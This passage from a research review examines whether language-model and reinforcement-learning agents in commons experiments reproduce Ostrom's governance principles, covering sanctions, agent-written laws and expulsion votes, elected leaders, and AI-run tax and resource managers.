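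This is good evidence for collective choice, but it doesn't show whether language models need sanctions, because no version removed only punishment. The prompt also mentions punishing those who violate the standards, so the agents did not have to come up with the idea themselves.

### Rewards where people use fines

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents choose whether to join a group with sanctions. In each of 15 rounds, each of seven agents chooses one of two groups, receives 20 tokens and puts some of them in the group's pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6, and the group's members share it equally. In one of the groups, members can then spend further tokens on one another. Each token spent either gives another member 1 token or takes away 3.

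If all seven agents join the same group, a token in the pot returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that contributed it. An agent that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains about 15.4. It would lose 18 if each of the other six spent one token on punishing it, so this small outlay is enough to deter free-riding as long as all six do so.

The design follows an experiment with people by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues in 2006. The table compares them with four of the models.

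| Players | Tokens contributed, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. The models had some reason to prefer rewards, since a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, whereas a punishment destroys four. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o also had no free-riders to punish, with a free-rider defined as an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer. By contrast, o1-mini's agents were free-riding 69% of the time, and they mostly joined the group that had no sanctions.

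When models do punish, the effect can be the opposite of what it is among people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026) reports that costly punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models where this could be tested.

Punishment increased cooperation in the human experiments used for comparison. But a designer who adds fines because they work on people may make a society of agents less cooperative.

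Dante got results closer to the human ones in *Behavior in Silico*, a dissertation that repeats the 1992 commons experiment of Ostrom, Walker and Gardner with language-model agents and reproduces its central results. Dante then varies the models, prompts, property rights and ways of coordinating, and adds uncertainty and hostile players. The match is useful for simulating such experiments, but it cannot show that the agents worked out the behavior for themselves, because the original results have been in print for decades and may have been in the models' training data.

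Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate less, which seems to contradict what van Erven and colleagues found in GovSim, but the two games reward different things. In GovSim's fishing game, an agent that thinks ahead can see that heavy fishing will soon leave it with nothing, and it can propose a limit to the others. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, agents contribute to a shared pot and cannot talk, and an agent that calculates carefully can see that contributing loses money unless others respond to it. Better reasoning helps agents foresee depletion, but it may make them less cooperative when they can gain by not contributing.

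*CoopEval* compared six models in four social dilemmas. Recent models consistently defected in games played only once, with or without reasoning switched on. Repeating the game increased cooperation, but much less when an agent's partners kept changing. Binding contracts and mediators that decide on the players' behalf increased cooperation the most.

### One greedy outsider

These groups all consist of agents with similar instructions, but *Restitution Over Deterrence* adds an adversary, in a fishing game like GovSim's. A single greedy outsider brought the stock to zero within two or three rounds, and social pressure did not stop it. Letting the agents vote by majority to return the offender's catch to the lake immediately improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, with eight runs per condition. Ejecting the outsider or returning the catch after a delay worked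 less well.

GovSim's arithmetic suggests why. Suppose four fishers take 10 tons each from a full lake and the outsider takes 50, leaving 10.

| Response to the outsider | Stock at the start of the second month |
|---|---|
| A warning | 20 tons |
| Ejection after the catch | 20 tons |
| Return of the catch after the fish have bred | 70 tons |
| Return of the catch before the fish breed | 100 tons |

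Ejecting the outsider prevents further theft but does not replace the fish already taken. The remaining four would have to stop fishing for two months before the lake again held 80 tons. If the outsider had taken 60 tons, the lake would have been dead, and ejection would have come too late to protect it.

Graduated penalties do badly in GovSim because one fisher can ask for everything in the lake. In Valencia, a farmer who steals water cannot drain the whole system in an afternoon, so the community can safely start with a small fine. A light first penalty makes sense only if the resource can survive the first offence and the offender cares about the second penalty. Limiting how much any one agent can take in a month would meet the first condition and make gradual escalation much safer.

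Restitution is also a weak deterrent. An outsider that takes 50 tons and loses all of them is only 10 tons worse off than if it had fished honestly. If the vote carries with probability *q*, the outsider expects to keep 50(1 − *q*) tons, so cheating still yields more than honest fishing whenever *q* is below 0.8. This matters less than it would in a village, because returning the fish protects the lake even if the offender never learns. The danger is that a majority that can confiscate any catch can also take an honest fisher's.

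Two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider by talking to it. Unlike the vote, talking depends on the offender responding to it.

### Does any model raise its penalties unprompted?

None of these experiments documents a group of agents that started with a light penalty and, without any suggestion from the designers, imposed heavier ones for repeated offences. Most of the designs ruled this out. Gupta and colleagues fixed the size of the penalty. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents spend more tokens to punish a worse offender, but shuffled the agents' identities every round, so no agent could recognise a repeat offender. The vote in *Restitution Over Deterrence* can impose only one sanction, the return of the catch.

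The nearest thing to a sanction created by the agents is the wording of a policy in Gupta and colleagues' rich lake environment. A group of DeepSeek-R1 agents began with a policy of full effort and had lowered it to 0.6 by round 10. The policy called for villagers to pay into a common fund in round 40, and for a strict range of effort "with penalties" in round 50. The villagers had no way to pay into a fund or to change the penalty. Ostrom would have called these clauses formal law, with no corresponding working rule. The policies quoted from GPT-4o's group never mention penalties.

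*MASTOC-LLM* (Tuoti, 2026) tests whether three agents keeping cows on a shared pasture spontaneously develop two of Ostrom's institutions, mutual monitoring and graduated sanctions. Each agent can add cows, remove them or leave the herd unchanged, with optional memory and messages. Preliminary runs have instead produced four recurring kinds of collapse. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world in which agents trade, talk and leave objects behind, an automated observer noted that agents repeatedly targeted others that entered defended territory. Repeated attacks on an intruder are not escalation, and calling them sanctions would require evidence of a shared boundary.

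Designers who want graduated sanctions currently build them into the system. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents edit, cites Ostrom and escalates from warnings to limits on activity, then suspension, and finally a ban. It also accounts for agents that keep no memory between sessions. For these agents, graduated sanctions serve mainly to contain damage, since an agent that won't remember a warning can't be deterred by it, but limiting its activity still reduces the harm it does.

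An experiment could detect escalating penalties if it let agents choose the size of each penalty, gave everyone a lasting name and a public record, and avoided mentioning warnings or repeat offences. The analyst would then check whether the penalty for taking 5 tons too many grows with the number of earlier offences. The offences compared should be the same size because repeat offenders may also take more each time.

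### Larger groups and slower collapses

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents by having each model write a strategy once and translate it into code. They asked for strategies that were either selfish or concerned for the group. The agents could not talk or punish, and they saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round.

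In the commons game, a player that extracts intensively gets twice as much in that round as one that holds back. Starting from a full stock, one such player lowers the next round's stock by about 16% in a group of four, but by only 0.8% in a group of 64. The immediate gain is the same in both groups, but in the larger one the player barely reduces the stock it will draw on later.

Willis and colleagues then simulated users who copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and welfare fell. These users copy successful strategies without seeing the harm those strategies do to everyone, much as Gupta's villagers could when they were able to imitate each other but not vote.

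Small groups can fail more slowly. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared electricity reserve that refilled fastest at an intermediate level. The agents knew their own needs but could not talk or see what the others had taken. All three model families preserved the reserve when total demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, early requests averaged 21% above it, so on average the agents asked for about as much as they needed. The model families ranged from 4% to 48% above the rate. Within five to seven rounds, the average reserve had dropped below the level at which it refilled fastest.

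The researchers calculated that players who cared only about their own supply would still have sustained the reserve if they gave the next round 95% of the weight of the present one. The language models behaved as if they gave later rounds less weight than that, although nobody had told them to.

Underuse can also end a run. In Gupta's rich lake, smaller models that began with altruistic norms sometimes fished too little and starved. Monitoring only for overuse would miss this, which is another reason to monitor the resource as well as its users.

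### Recall or discovery

*Governing the Commons* and the 1992 experiment are famous, and GovSim's code and prompts are public. Agents that agree on a quota and reprimand a cheater may therefore only be repeating what was in their training data, in which case their behavior would be evidence about that data.

Some results look very much like recall from training. In Gürerk's experiment, many people at first avoided the group with sanctions, then moved there after seeing how it fared. Llama-3.3-70B's agents chose the group with sanctions in about 523 of 525 decisions, so they had almost nothing left to learn. Gupta and colleagues themselves warn that models may retrieve cooperative behavior from training when a game's rewards are explicit.

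Other results count against the simplest version of the objection. Llama-3-8B had surely encountered the tragedy of the commons in its training data, yet it emptied the lake in the first month. Knowing that overfishing ruins a commons does not tell an agent how many fish to leave. Models also do not reliably reproduce published findings. According to textbooks, contributions to a public good usually decline over time, and punishment helps to sustain them. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, most models' first contributions matched people's but did not then decline, and punishment often backfired. An agent reciting the textbook findings would have got both right. These agents seem to draw on a general idea of decent conduct, perhaps strengthened by their training as helpful assistants, rather than a detailed script.

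People recall institutions too. Participants in Janssen and Ostrom's experiment who had already played under private property imitated it when they made their own rules. Irrigators learn their institutions from their parents, and these still count as institutions. Recall is therefore no objection to the claim that agents can run an institution. But an agent that already knows an institution provides no evidence about how hard it is to find one, or whether trial and error or reasoning would lead agents to it.

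Several designs reduce the problem. The most common is to change the story but keep the mathematics, as GovSim does with its pasture and river. Curvo and colleagues added a shared house where rubbish piles up, and also translated the fishery into Japanese. Models did worse on the pasture and river than at the lake, which is consistent with the fishing story having cued their behavior. But Piatti and colleagues point out that the pasture and river also require agents to track two quantities instead of one. The energy reserve is less like the textbook examples, but its agents also lost the ability to talk, so their failure cannot be attributed to the unfamiliar setting.

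Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs, which stops an agent from matching a table of rewards to a game it has read about. But their prompt still describes a villager who fishes from a lake shared with others in the community, a very strong reminder of Ostrom's work. Their rich lake is more informative because the familiar lesson about restraint can be wrong there. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 settled on cautious fishing and lasted about 30 rounds whatever norms they started with. DeepSeek-R1 cut its effort early, later raised it a little, and often reached the 50-round limit, which looks more like learning from the lake.

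A cleaner test would use a resource with an invented name and leave out villagers, fish and pastures. If a practice disappears when only the names change, the names were prompting it. A practice that survives may still come from a strong model recognising the structure of the game, so researchers should also ask the agents afterwards what the game reminds them of. Training a model on text that never mentions shared resources would be better still, but it would be expensive, and stories about greed and fair shares are so common that they would be hard to filter out.

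The most informative version of the test would include a case where Ostrom's advice to start with a small penalty is wrong. On a lake that one large theft can destroy, the group needs to recover the catch at once. On a lake where thefts are small and monitors often accuse the innocent, it should begin with a warning. Agents that had only learned Ostrom's list would begin with a warning on both lakes. Agents that worked out their rules from the condition of each resource would treat the lakes differently before the first one was empty.

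## Language-model agents that make their own rules

In Gupta's fishery, villagers could vote for a policy "with penalties", but the program could not impose any. Collective choice, Ostrom's third principle, requires votes that change the rules, which grid worlds do not allow. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, avoided this limit by letting language-model agents write laws as short computer programs that run inside the game.

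### From proposal to law

The experiment, GovSim-SelfGovern, adds law-making and hunger to GovSim's 12-round fishery for five agents. Every agent needs 7 fish per round, from its catch or its savings. An agent that falls short starves and leaves the game for good.

The lake comes in three versions. In the first, it always holds up to 100 fish, so it yields 50 per round, and the group needs only 35. In the second, its capacity shrinks to 65, and the group survives only if it saves the early surplus. In the third, its capacity shrinks to 56 and its yield falls to 28, which is enough for four agents but not five.

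After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose a law, written as a program. A law can change catch limits, savings accounts, the common treasury, the share of an excess catch that the game confiscates, and who is a member. A checker runs each proposal on a copy of the game. It rejects laws that create fish out of nothing, set a limit too low for someone to survive, or expel everybody, and the agent that proposed the law gets two chances to fix the error. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs in every later round until the agents repeal or amend it.

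In round 3 of a game on the shrinking lake that could feed only four, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed a law to expel members if the stock fell below 60% of capacity. The program would divide half the capacity by 7 and keep only that many members, expelling the newest first. At a capacity of 56, four could stay. The stock was still above the threshold when the checker ran the program, so nothing changed and the ballot listed no effects. The agents passed the law by three votes to two. The program expelled one member in the next round, and the group reached round 12 without anyone starving.

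The voters apparently missed a flaw in the law. All five agents had been there from the start, so "newest first" could not rank them, and the program would have picked whichever agent was first in its list.

Even so, this is much closer to a rule in Crawford and Ostrom's sense than anything in the earlier simulations. The group collectively chose the condition and the consequence. But because the computer carried out the consequence, no agent had to watch the others or give anything up to enforce the rule.

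### Plenty and scarcity

Rehm tested eight models from four companies, with five runs per model in each condition. A run counted as a success if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved.

| Lake | Success without law-making | Success with law-making |
|---|---|---|
| More than enough for five | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough, if the group saves | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Not enough for five | 0% | 2.5% |

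The gain on the rich lake is promising but not secure. In 12 of the 40 matched pairs of runs, only the run with law-making succeeded, compared with 3 pairs in which only the run without it did. This difference gives *p* = .035, but *p* rises to .211 after correction for Rehm's six comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four out of five with law-making, accounting for almost half of the net gain of nine runs. Mistral Small 4 did worse with law-making than without. On the two poorer lakes, law-making brought no reliable improvement.

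The measure of success is also generous, because an expelled agent does not count as starved. In the only successful run on the poorest lake, the five agents had passed a law that expelled four of them.

Across the three lakes, the agents put 2,171 valid proposals to a vote and passed 531.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limit | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
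| Expulsion, with the member named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Expulsion that would take effect later, if at all | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Rehm concludes that the agents failed at voting rather than drafting, because they wrote laws that would have saved the group and then rejected them. This is partly fair. In the ordinary games and those with a stocked treasury, agents voted for expulsion bills they had written 66% of the time when the ballot named other agents, but only 19% of the time when it named the author.

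However, many of the bills deserved to fail. On the poorest lake, 91 of the 118 bills that named someone would have expelled at least two members, even though a well-kept lake could feed four. Only one of these bills passed, by three votes to two, and three of the four members it expelled voted for it. Its author described it in a comment as a fair lottery, but the program ranked members by length of service. The voters saw only the bill's summary and effects, not its code.

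### Postponing an expulsion

Rehm investigated why postponed expulsions passed more often by putting edited versions of a law that one group had enacted to a vote 2,400 times. The law limits catches when fish are scarce, then expels anyone who still cannot reach the survival line. One version took effect at once, and its ballot named the agent to be expelled, while another would take effect only if the stock fell to 10 fish. Matching versions raised the same agent's catch limit instead of expelling it.

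Voters approved the immediate expulsion 8.3% of the time and the postponed one 54.7% of the time. They approved the harmless versions 60.1% and 63.0% of the time, respectively. Expelling an agent instead of helping it lowered a bill's support by about 52 points when the effect was immediate, but only 8 points when it was postponed.

Two-thirds of the voters who saw the summary of the postponed law mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had not simply overlooked it. Showing voters the full program instead of the summary lowered support for both versions of the law but left a wide gap, 4.2% against 35.4%.

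This could be seen as moral evasion, though the agents may also object less to a postponed expulsion because it might never happen. That would be a reasonable response to an uncertain harm. Of the 66 laws with postponed expulsions that agents enacted in the actual games, only 24 were in runs that later expelled anyone.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) draws on the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who distinguished choosing rules from making choices within them. People tend to find it easier to agree on a rule when they are unsure how it will affect them, and may do so even if they disagree about a particular outcome. A vote to expel a named agent is more like a verdict than a rule, because the voters already know whom it will hurt.

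Part of the replay fits this account. Agents approved a postponed law about 55% of the time, whether it would expel them or another agent. When the ballot named the agent who would be expelled, approval fell to 51% if that was another agent and to 14% if it was the voter. But there was little uncertainty even without the name, because every ballot showed the agents' latest catches. Only one agent had caught 5 fish while the others had caught 7, so a careful voter could have worked out who was at risk.

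### One ruler or a full treasury

Rehm also varied who could enact laws, how long the models reasoned, and what the group owned. All of these tests used the lake that could not feed five agents.

| Arrangement | Success | Expulsion bills enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 5 of 147 |
| Single ruler, no vote | 15.0% | 32 of 32 |
| Majority vote, extended reasoning | 27.5% | 47 of 156 |
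| Majority vote, 100 fish in the treasury | 27.5% | 5 of 49 |

The single ruler could enact any valid law, but the checker would reject a law that expelled the ruler. Without a vote, every expulsion went through, but the improvement over majority rule was not statistically significant (*p* = .062). All six successes came from two of the eight models. The rulers also enacted slightly fewer laws per run than the majorities, so the result does not isolate the effect of concentrated power.

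By contrast, the treasury could cover the group's shortfall for the whole game. The group has 28 fish to share each round and needs 35, so 100 fish would make up the difference for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasts. Ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. The agents still had to pass laws to distribute the fish, and some got this wrong. One law topped up poor members' accounts without taking anything from the treasury. It passed the checker because nobody was poor at the time, but whenever someone became poor, the checker cancelled the payment because it created fish out of nothing.

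With extended reasoning, by contrast, all 11 successful groups reduced their membership. So expulsion is one of several responses to scarcity, and the agents rarely proposed it when they had something else to share.

### Boundaries and penalties

These agents can expel one another by law, so they control who may fish, which is part of Ostrom's first principle, clear boundaries. But Ostrom's boundaries mainly protect members from outsiders, and this lake has no outsiders. In the laws that Rehm quotes, the agents choose whom to expel by length of service, poverty or place in a list. The expelled agents have broken no rule, so expulsion here is a way to cut demand, not a sanction.

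The game has a built-in penalty for breaking a catch limit. By default it confiscates the whole excess, and agents can change only the fraction confiscated. A law can use each agent's last catch and total catch, but the game has no field for recording offences, so agents would need an indirect way to make penalties rise with repeat offences.

Agents drafted escalating penalties when they could write laws in ordinary language. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) had six agents play a resource-gathering game, a public-goods game and a trading game. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two changes to an initially blank constitution, which the group adopted or rejected by majority vote. One group of traders agreed to warn any trader who fell short of their goals. Two consecutive warnings cut the trader's share by 10%, and after three the trader could be eliminated.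 The instructions had not suggested warnings or escalating penalties.

This is the clearest case of agents writing Ostrom's fifth principle unprompted, but the rule existed only as text because nothing in the game counted warnings or reduced shares. In 29 of the 30 runs, agents adopted some administrative penalty like this one, which they expected an authority to apply. They never adopted a rule under which members would pay to punish each other, although the public-goods game had an action for that.

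Niranjani and colleagues' results suggest that the agents were willing to have penalties but assigned enforcement to somebody else, which leaves Ostrom's question of who will enforce the rules unanswered. This is narrower than their own inference that a self-governing group is reluctant to legislate sanctions against its own members.

The researchers compared these constitutions with ones that a search program had developed in advance by testing many versions. In the public-goods game, the program's rules required agents to contribute all 10 tokens each round and to spend a token punishing anyone who gave less. Groups under these rules scored 0.47 on a combined measure of wealth, survival and conflict, compared with 0.38 for groups that wrote their own. The punishment rule may not explain the difference, because the detailed results record no spending on punishment in any of these runs. The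 agents may simply have obeyed the rule to contribute.

When the researchers changed the game so that the common pot shrank by a quarter instead of growing by half, contributing became wasteful. Groups under the ready-made constitution still had to contribute and scored 0.48, while groups that wrote their own rules scored 0.54. Groups with no constitution scored 0.51, so writing their own rules helped only a little, but it did not bind agents to a harmful rule. Ostrom argued for letting users change their rules for much the same reason, since they can see when conditions have changed.

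### Due process or a sentence in the prompt?

Rehm tested the agents' attitude to fair procedure by putting the same law, which would permanently expel a named agent, to a vote 5,760 times and varying the note that preceded it. Without a note, half the ballots on expelling a peer were in favour. Support fell by 10 points when a note said that the expelled agent would not survive. It fell by 28 points, with declines in all eight models, when a note said that expulsion was permitted only after a documented violation, public evidence and a warning in an earlier round.

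The first note gives voters a consequence to weigh, while the second makes the bill unlawful, since nobody had documented a violation, produced evidence or issued a warning. An agent that merely follows instructions should then vote no, so the result doesn't show that the agents value procedure more than life. On this reading, the surprising figure is the 22.5% of ballots that still approved the expulsion.

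The results with extended reasoning are some evidence that the models did more than react to wording. These figures combine votes on expelling oneself and on expelling a peer when the lake could not feed five. Without extended reasoning, the procedural note made almost no difference, with approval on 34 of 70 ballots without it and 30 of 70 with it. Extended reasoning raised approval to 53 ballots when there was no note and lowered it to 18 when there was one. Models that reasoned at length seem to have checked whether the bill met the conditions.

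Other notes of only a sentence or two could change the vote. On the same lake, agents accepted their own expulsion 34% of the time. A note praising sacrifice for the community raised this to 91%, and one telling agents to put their own survival first lowered it to 2.5%.

A better test would keep the procedural note and vary whether the agent received a public warning before it broke the rule. Voters who understand due process should support expulsion more when the agent was warned. A further version could replace the warning with an arbitrary formality of the same length, to see whether any unmet condition has the same effect. Until someone runs such tests, the evidence supports only the claim that agents often apply a fair procedure when someone states it for them.

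### Somewhere to take a dispute

Rehm's agents can argue after each harvest, but they lack the kind of forum described in Ostrom's sixth principle, where someone hears complaints and rules on them. An agent that objects to a law as unfair to it can only propose another law.

*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a real forum. It simulated a company and its three workers over four months. The company could cut wages or demand overtime, and the workers could negotiate, strike or sue. One language model acted as judge and could impose penalties only under existing law. Another acted as legislature and wrote new laws when lawsuits exposed gaps. Rulings had consequences inside the simulation, so the parties had a reason to use the court.

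Workers averaged 67.5 on a measure of welfare with this legal system and 58.8 without it. Their welfare averaged 69.6 when filing a lawsuit required fees and counted as absence from work, and 74.7 when it did not. Both results fit Ostrom's view that people should have low-cost access to a forum for resolving disputes. But Wang and colleagues ran each setting only six times, and the scores varied too much to rule out chance.

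Control of the court had a more visible effect. In one setting, any ruling or new law that favoured the workers had a 70% chance of being reversed in the company's favour. Workers then filed about half as many lawsuits, while the company filed more than four per run, up from about one. Ostrom wanted officials who answer to the users because the stronger party can otherwise use a forum against the weaker one.

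The workers and the company did not create this court, choose its judge or vote on its laws, and the agents were playing people in a human legal conflict. Most other work in this area also imitates human procedure. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026), a survey, describes simulations of trials and other legal disputes, and *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) simulates mediation. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a dispute over a payment that a software agent had blocked, but the scenario is illustrative, and a panel of three humans decides the dispute. None of these studies lets agents that share a resource set up a forum and take their own disputes to it.

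### Leaders and laws without force

Groups can also choose a leader instead of a rule. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to the GovSim fishery. In each of up to six rounds, four candidates with different personalities wrote agendas, and the one who got the most votes from the other agents won. The winner could steer the discussion and report on the harvest, but every agent decided for itself how much to catch.

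Across 640 simulations, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more in total and survived 128.6% longer than groups without leaders. The results for GPT-4o agents in groups of eight, told to be truthful, show where elections helped.

| Leadership | Total catch | Rounds survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected leader | 179 | 4.5 |
| Permanent leader who competes with the group | 101 | 1.1 |
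| Permanent leader who cares about self and group | 221 | 5.8 |

Groups with a good permanent leader did better than groups that held elections. The advantage of voting was that it usually kept bad leaders out, since competitive candidates often received no votes. Groups that held elections also divided the catch less equally, because competitive candidates went on overfishing after they lost.

Some of the gain may come from the agents' personalities rather than from elections. The leaderless groups consisted entirely of neutral agents, whereas half the agents in each eight-member group with elections were candidates, many with personalities that made them fish lightly. A fairer comparison would have used the same eight agents without an election.

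Faulkner and colleagues relate their design to Ostrom's principles and suggest that discussion allows for participation and conflict resolution. But agents do not have to follow the winning agenda, and the researchers leave enforcing group rules to future work.

Other simulations have agents make laws without facing the consequences. *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) gave groups of agents legal dilemmas about AI and had them propose rules, defend them and vote. A winning proposal earned its proposer 10 points but was never put into effect. In groups made up of copies of one model, agents often voted for themselves (87% of the time for Llama 2). In mixed groups they did so much less, and a quarter of the rounds produced no winner. These results describe how models persuade and form alliances, but they cannot show whether agents make good rules, because the points did not depend on a rule's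 quality.

### The rules that agents cannot change

Rehm's agents have real power over the everyday, operational rules. The experimenter still fixes most of the constitutional rules, and this affects which laws the agents write and pass.

The voting rule, for example, is not among the things a law can change. Both of the expulsion laws described above that saved a group from starvation passed by three votes to two. Neither would have passed if expulsion had required four votes. A cautious group might well insist on that requirement, but the agents could not adopt it. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* treats which rules belong at which level, and how hard each should be to amend, as matters for deliberate design.

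The large number of expulsion bills partly reflects Rehm's own constitution. The checker allows expulsion but rejects any law that sets an agent's catch limit plus savings below 7, which would starve the agent. If all five agents have empty accounts, their limits must add up to at least 35, and no law can bring the total down to the 28 fish that the poorest lake can replace. The group then has to expel someone or find fish elsewhere.

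The list of permitted actions also shaped which rules the agents could make. Every agent's instructions listed making an active member inactive as something a law could do, so the agents did not have to invent expulsion. They could not appoint a guard, create a court or grant a right of appeal that the program would enforce.

Membership is the only constitutional matter the agents control. They can expel an agent, which removes its vote, but they cannot change how votes count.

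Some designers want only humans to set the highest-level rules. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose an economy in which agents write operational laws as programs on a public blockchain, under founding contracts that only humans can write or alter. Humans also judge disputes and set the standards the system uses to evaluate agents. Ruan and Zhang plan to test groups of 50 to 1,000 agents, but Rehm notes that they report no completed evaluation.

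Rehm suggests instead letting agents rewrite the list of permitted actions. They could then create offices and procedures the experimenter had not thought of, though someone would still have to decide how the first vote on that list would work.

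## Outside authority and the right to self-government

Ostrom's last two principles, recognition of the right to organise and nested enterprises, concern how a community that looks after a forest or canal relates to the state and to other authorities and organisations around it. Both were only weakly associated with success in the field studies, but experiments can show more directly how an outside authority affects a group.

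### A quota on firewood

*Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) describes a game that 112 people played in rural Colombia, in groups of eight. In each round, every player divided eight months between gathering firewood and working for a wage. Firewood paid better, but gathering it eroded the soil and spoiled everyone's water. A group did best if each member gathered for one month. Purely selfish players would gather for six months each and earn only 24% of the possible points.

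In the first stage nobody could talk, and villagers gathered for a little over four months on average. Nine groups could then talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five still couldn't talk, but the experimenters set them a quota of one month. Each villager had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected and, if inspected, would lose 100 points for every month over the quota. The expected fine for an extra month was therefore 6.25 points, too little to make compliance profitable. Even so, theory predicts that selfish players would cut back from six months to five, and that their expected earnings after fines would rise by 73%.

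The quota cut gathering to 2.6 months in the first three rounds, but by the last three it was back to 4.1, statistically the same as before the quota. Earnings had by then fallen to 366 points a round, from 403 just before the quota. In the groups that could talk, gathering fell from 4.4 months to 3.5 and stayed low, and earnings rose from 370 points to 471.

Cardenas and colleagues conclude that the rule crowded out concern for the group. They compared each villager's choice with the one that would have earned that villager the most, given what the others did. Just before the quota, villagers spent about 3.5 fewer months gathering than this benchmark. By the end, the gap was 1.7 months, or 0.4 months excluding one group that behaved very differently.

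That exception matters because there were only five regulated groups. Its members earned 641 of a possible 645 points a round, so they must have kept almost exactly to the quota. Fines also explain part of the drop in earnings from 403 to 366. Someone who gathers for 4.1 months can expect to lose about 20 points a round to fines, roughly half of that drop.

The design also makes it hard to say why the rule failed. Outsiders set a quota for the regulated groups, which could not discuss it, while the other groups could talk but had no quota. No group wrote the same quota for itself, so the rule may have failed because outsiders imposed it, because they barely enforced it, or because nobody could talk about it. The inspections also did little to reassure villagers, because they saw who was inspected but not whether that person had broken the rule.

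The result still counts against the common policy assumption that external authorities must solve all collective-action problems. Ostrom (2000), in *Crowding out Citizenship*, objected to this assumption and traced it to a single model of rational behaviour. A reinforcement learner that cares only about its own reward fits that model. Because it has no concern for the group that a weak quota could undermine, the quota should help it as theory predicts. A government that tested the Colombian policy on such agents would wrongly conclude that the policy helps people too.

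### A tax setter that learns

Researchers have also trained the authority itself. In an early example, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), one reinforcement learner set income taxes for others. Four or ten simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses over ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the tax setter chose a rate for each income bracket, and the program divided the revenue equally among the workers.

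The workers and the tax setter were both learning, so each kept changing the problem the other had to solve. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the workers adapt to widely varying random taxes before the tax setter began to optimise. With four workers, the learned taxes raised the product of equality and productivity by 12% over a standard formula from economic theory, and with ten workers by 8.6%.

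The workers learned to avoid some of the tax by moving income between years. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins a year and 10% on anything above that. Someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, while someone who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other pays 60. The trained tax setter improved welfare despite such tactics.

Zheng and colleagues warned that their results were not ready for use as real policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of the tax schemes depends on how one measures welfare, and on workers having no responses outside the modelled actions. The workers could not, for instance, vote the tax setter out. They also could not ruin the commons, because wood and stone kept reappearing in fixed places.

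### A manager for the common pool

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained an AI manager for a resource that can run out and tested it with human players. The pool holds at most 200 units. In each round, the manager offers part of it to each of four players, who keep some of their offer and return the rest. The amount they return grows by 40% when it goes back into the pool. Games in the first experiment lasted up to 40 rounds, a limit the players did not know, and ended early if the pool ran out.

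If the manager divides a full pool equally, each player receives 50 units. When all four return 35.7, each keeps 14.3 and the pool refills. If one player returns nothing and the others still return 35.7, that player keeps all 50, but the pool falls to 150 and everyone's next equal share is 37.5.

The researchers compared the trained manager with three fixed rules. If *R* is the pool and *c*ᵢ is what player *i* returned in the last round, the player's offer is

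*w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × *c*ᵢ/(the sum of all four returns).

Setting *w* to 1 gives equal shares, 0 gives shares in proportion to returns, and 0.5 gives a mixture.

Koster and colleagues first built neural networks that imitated people playing the game. They then trained the manager in games with these imitations, rewarding it for the total that players kept. Finally, forty groups of people played under each arrangement.

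| How the pool was divided | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% |
| Mixture | 30% | 30% |
| In proportion to returns | 60% | 0% |
| Trained manager | 65% | about 36% |

The proportional rule created the same poverty trap as in the network of overlapping pools: one lapse excluded a player for good, and games often continued with only one player. Groups under the trained manager kept about two and a half times as much as groups under the proportional rule, and the Gini coefficient fell from just under 0.4 to just over 0.2. The manager both sustained the pool and kept players active, which neither fixed rule did. Its pool did not last significantly longer than under the proportional rule, and its average number of active players was not significantly higher than under the mixture.

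The manager typically withheld offers from a player who returned nothing, but only for one to five rounds. It then made a generous offer to bring the player back. It shared more equally when the pool was full and favoured players who returned more when the pool was low.

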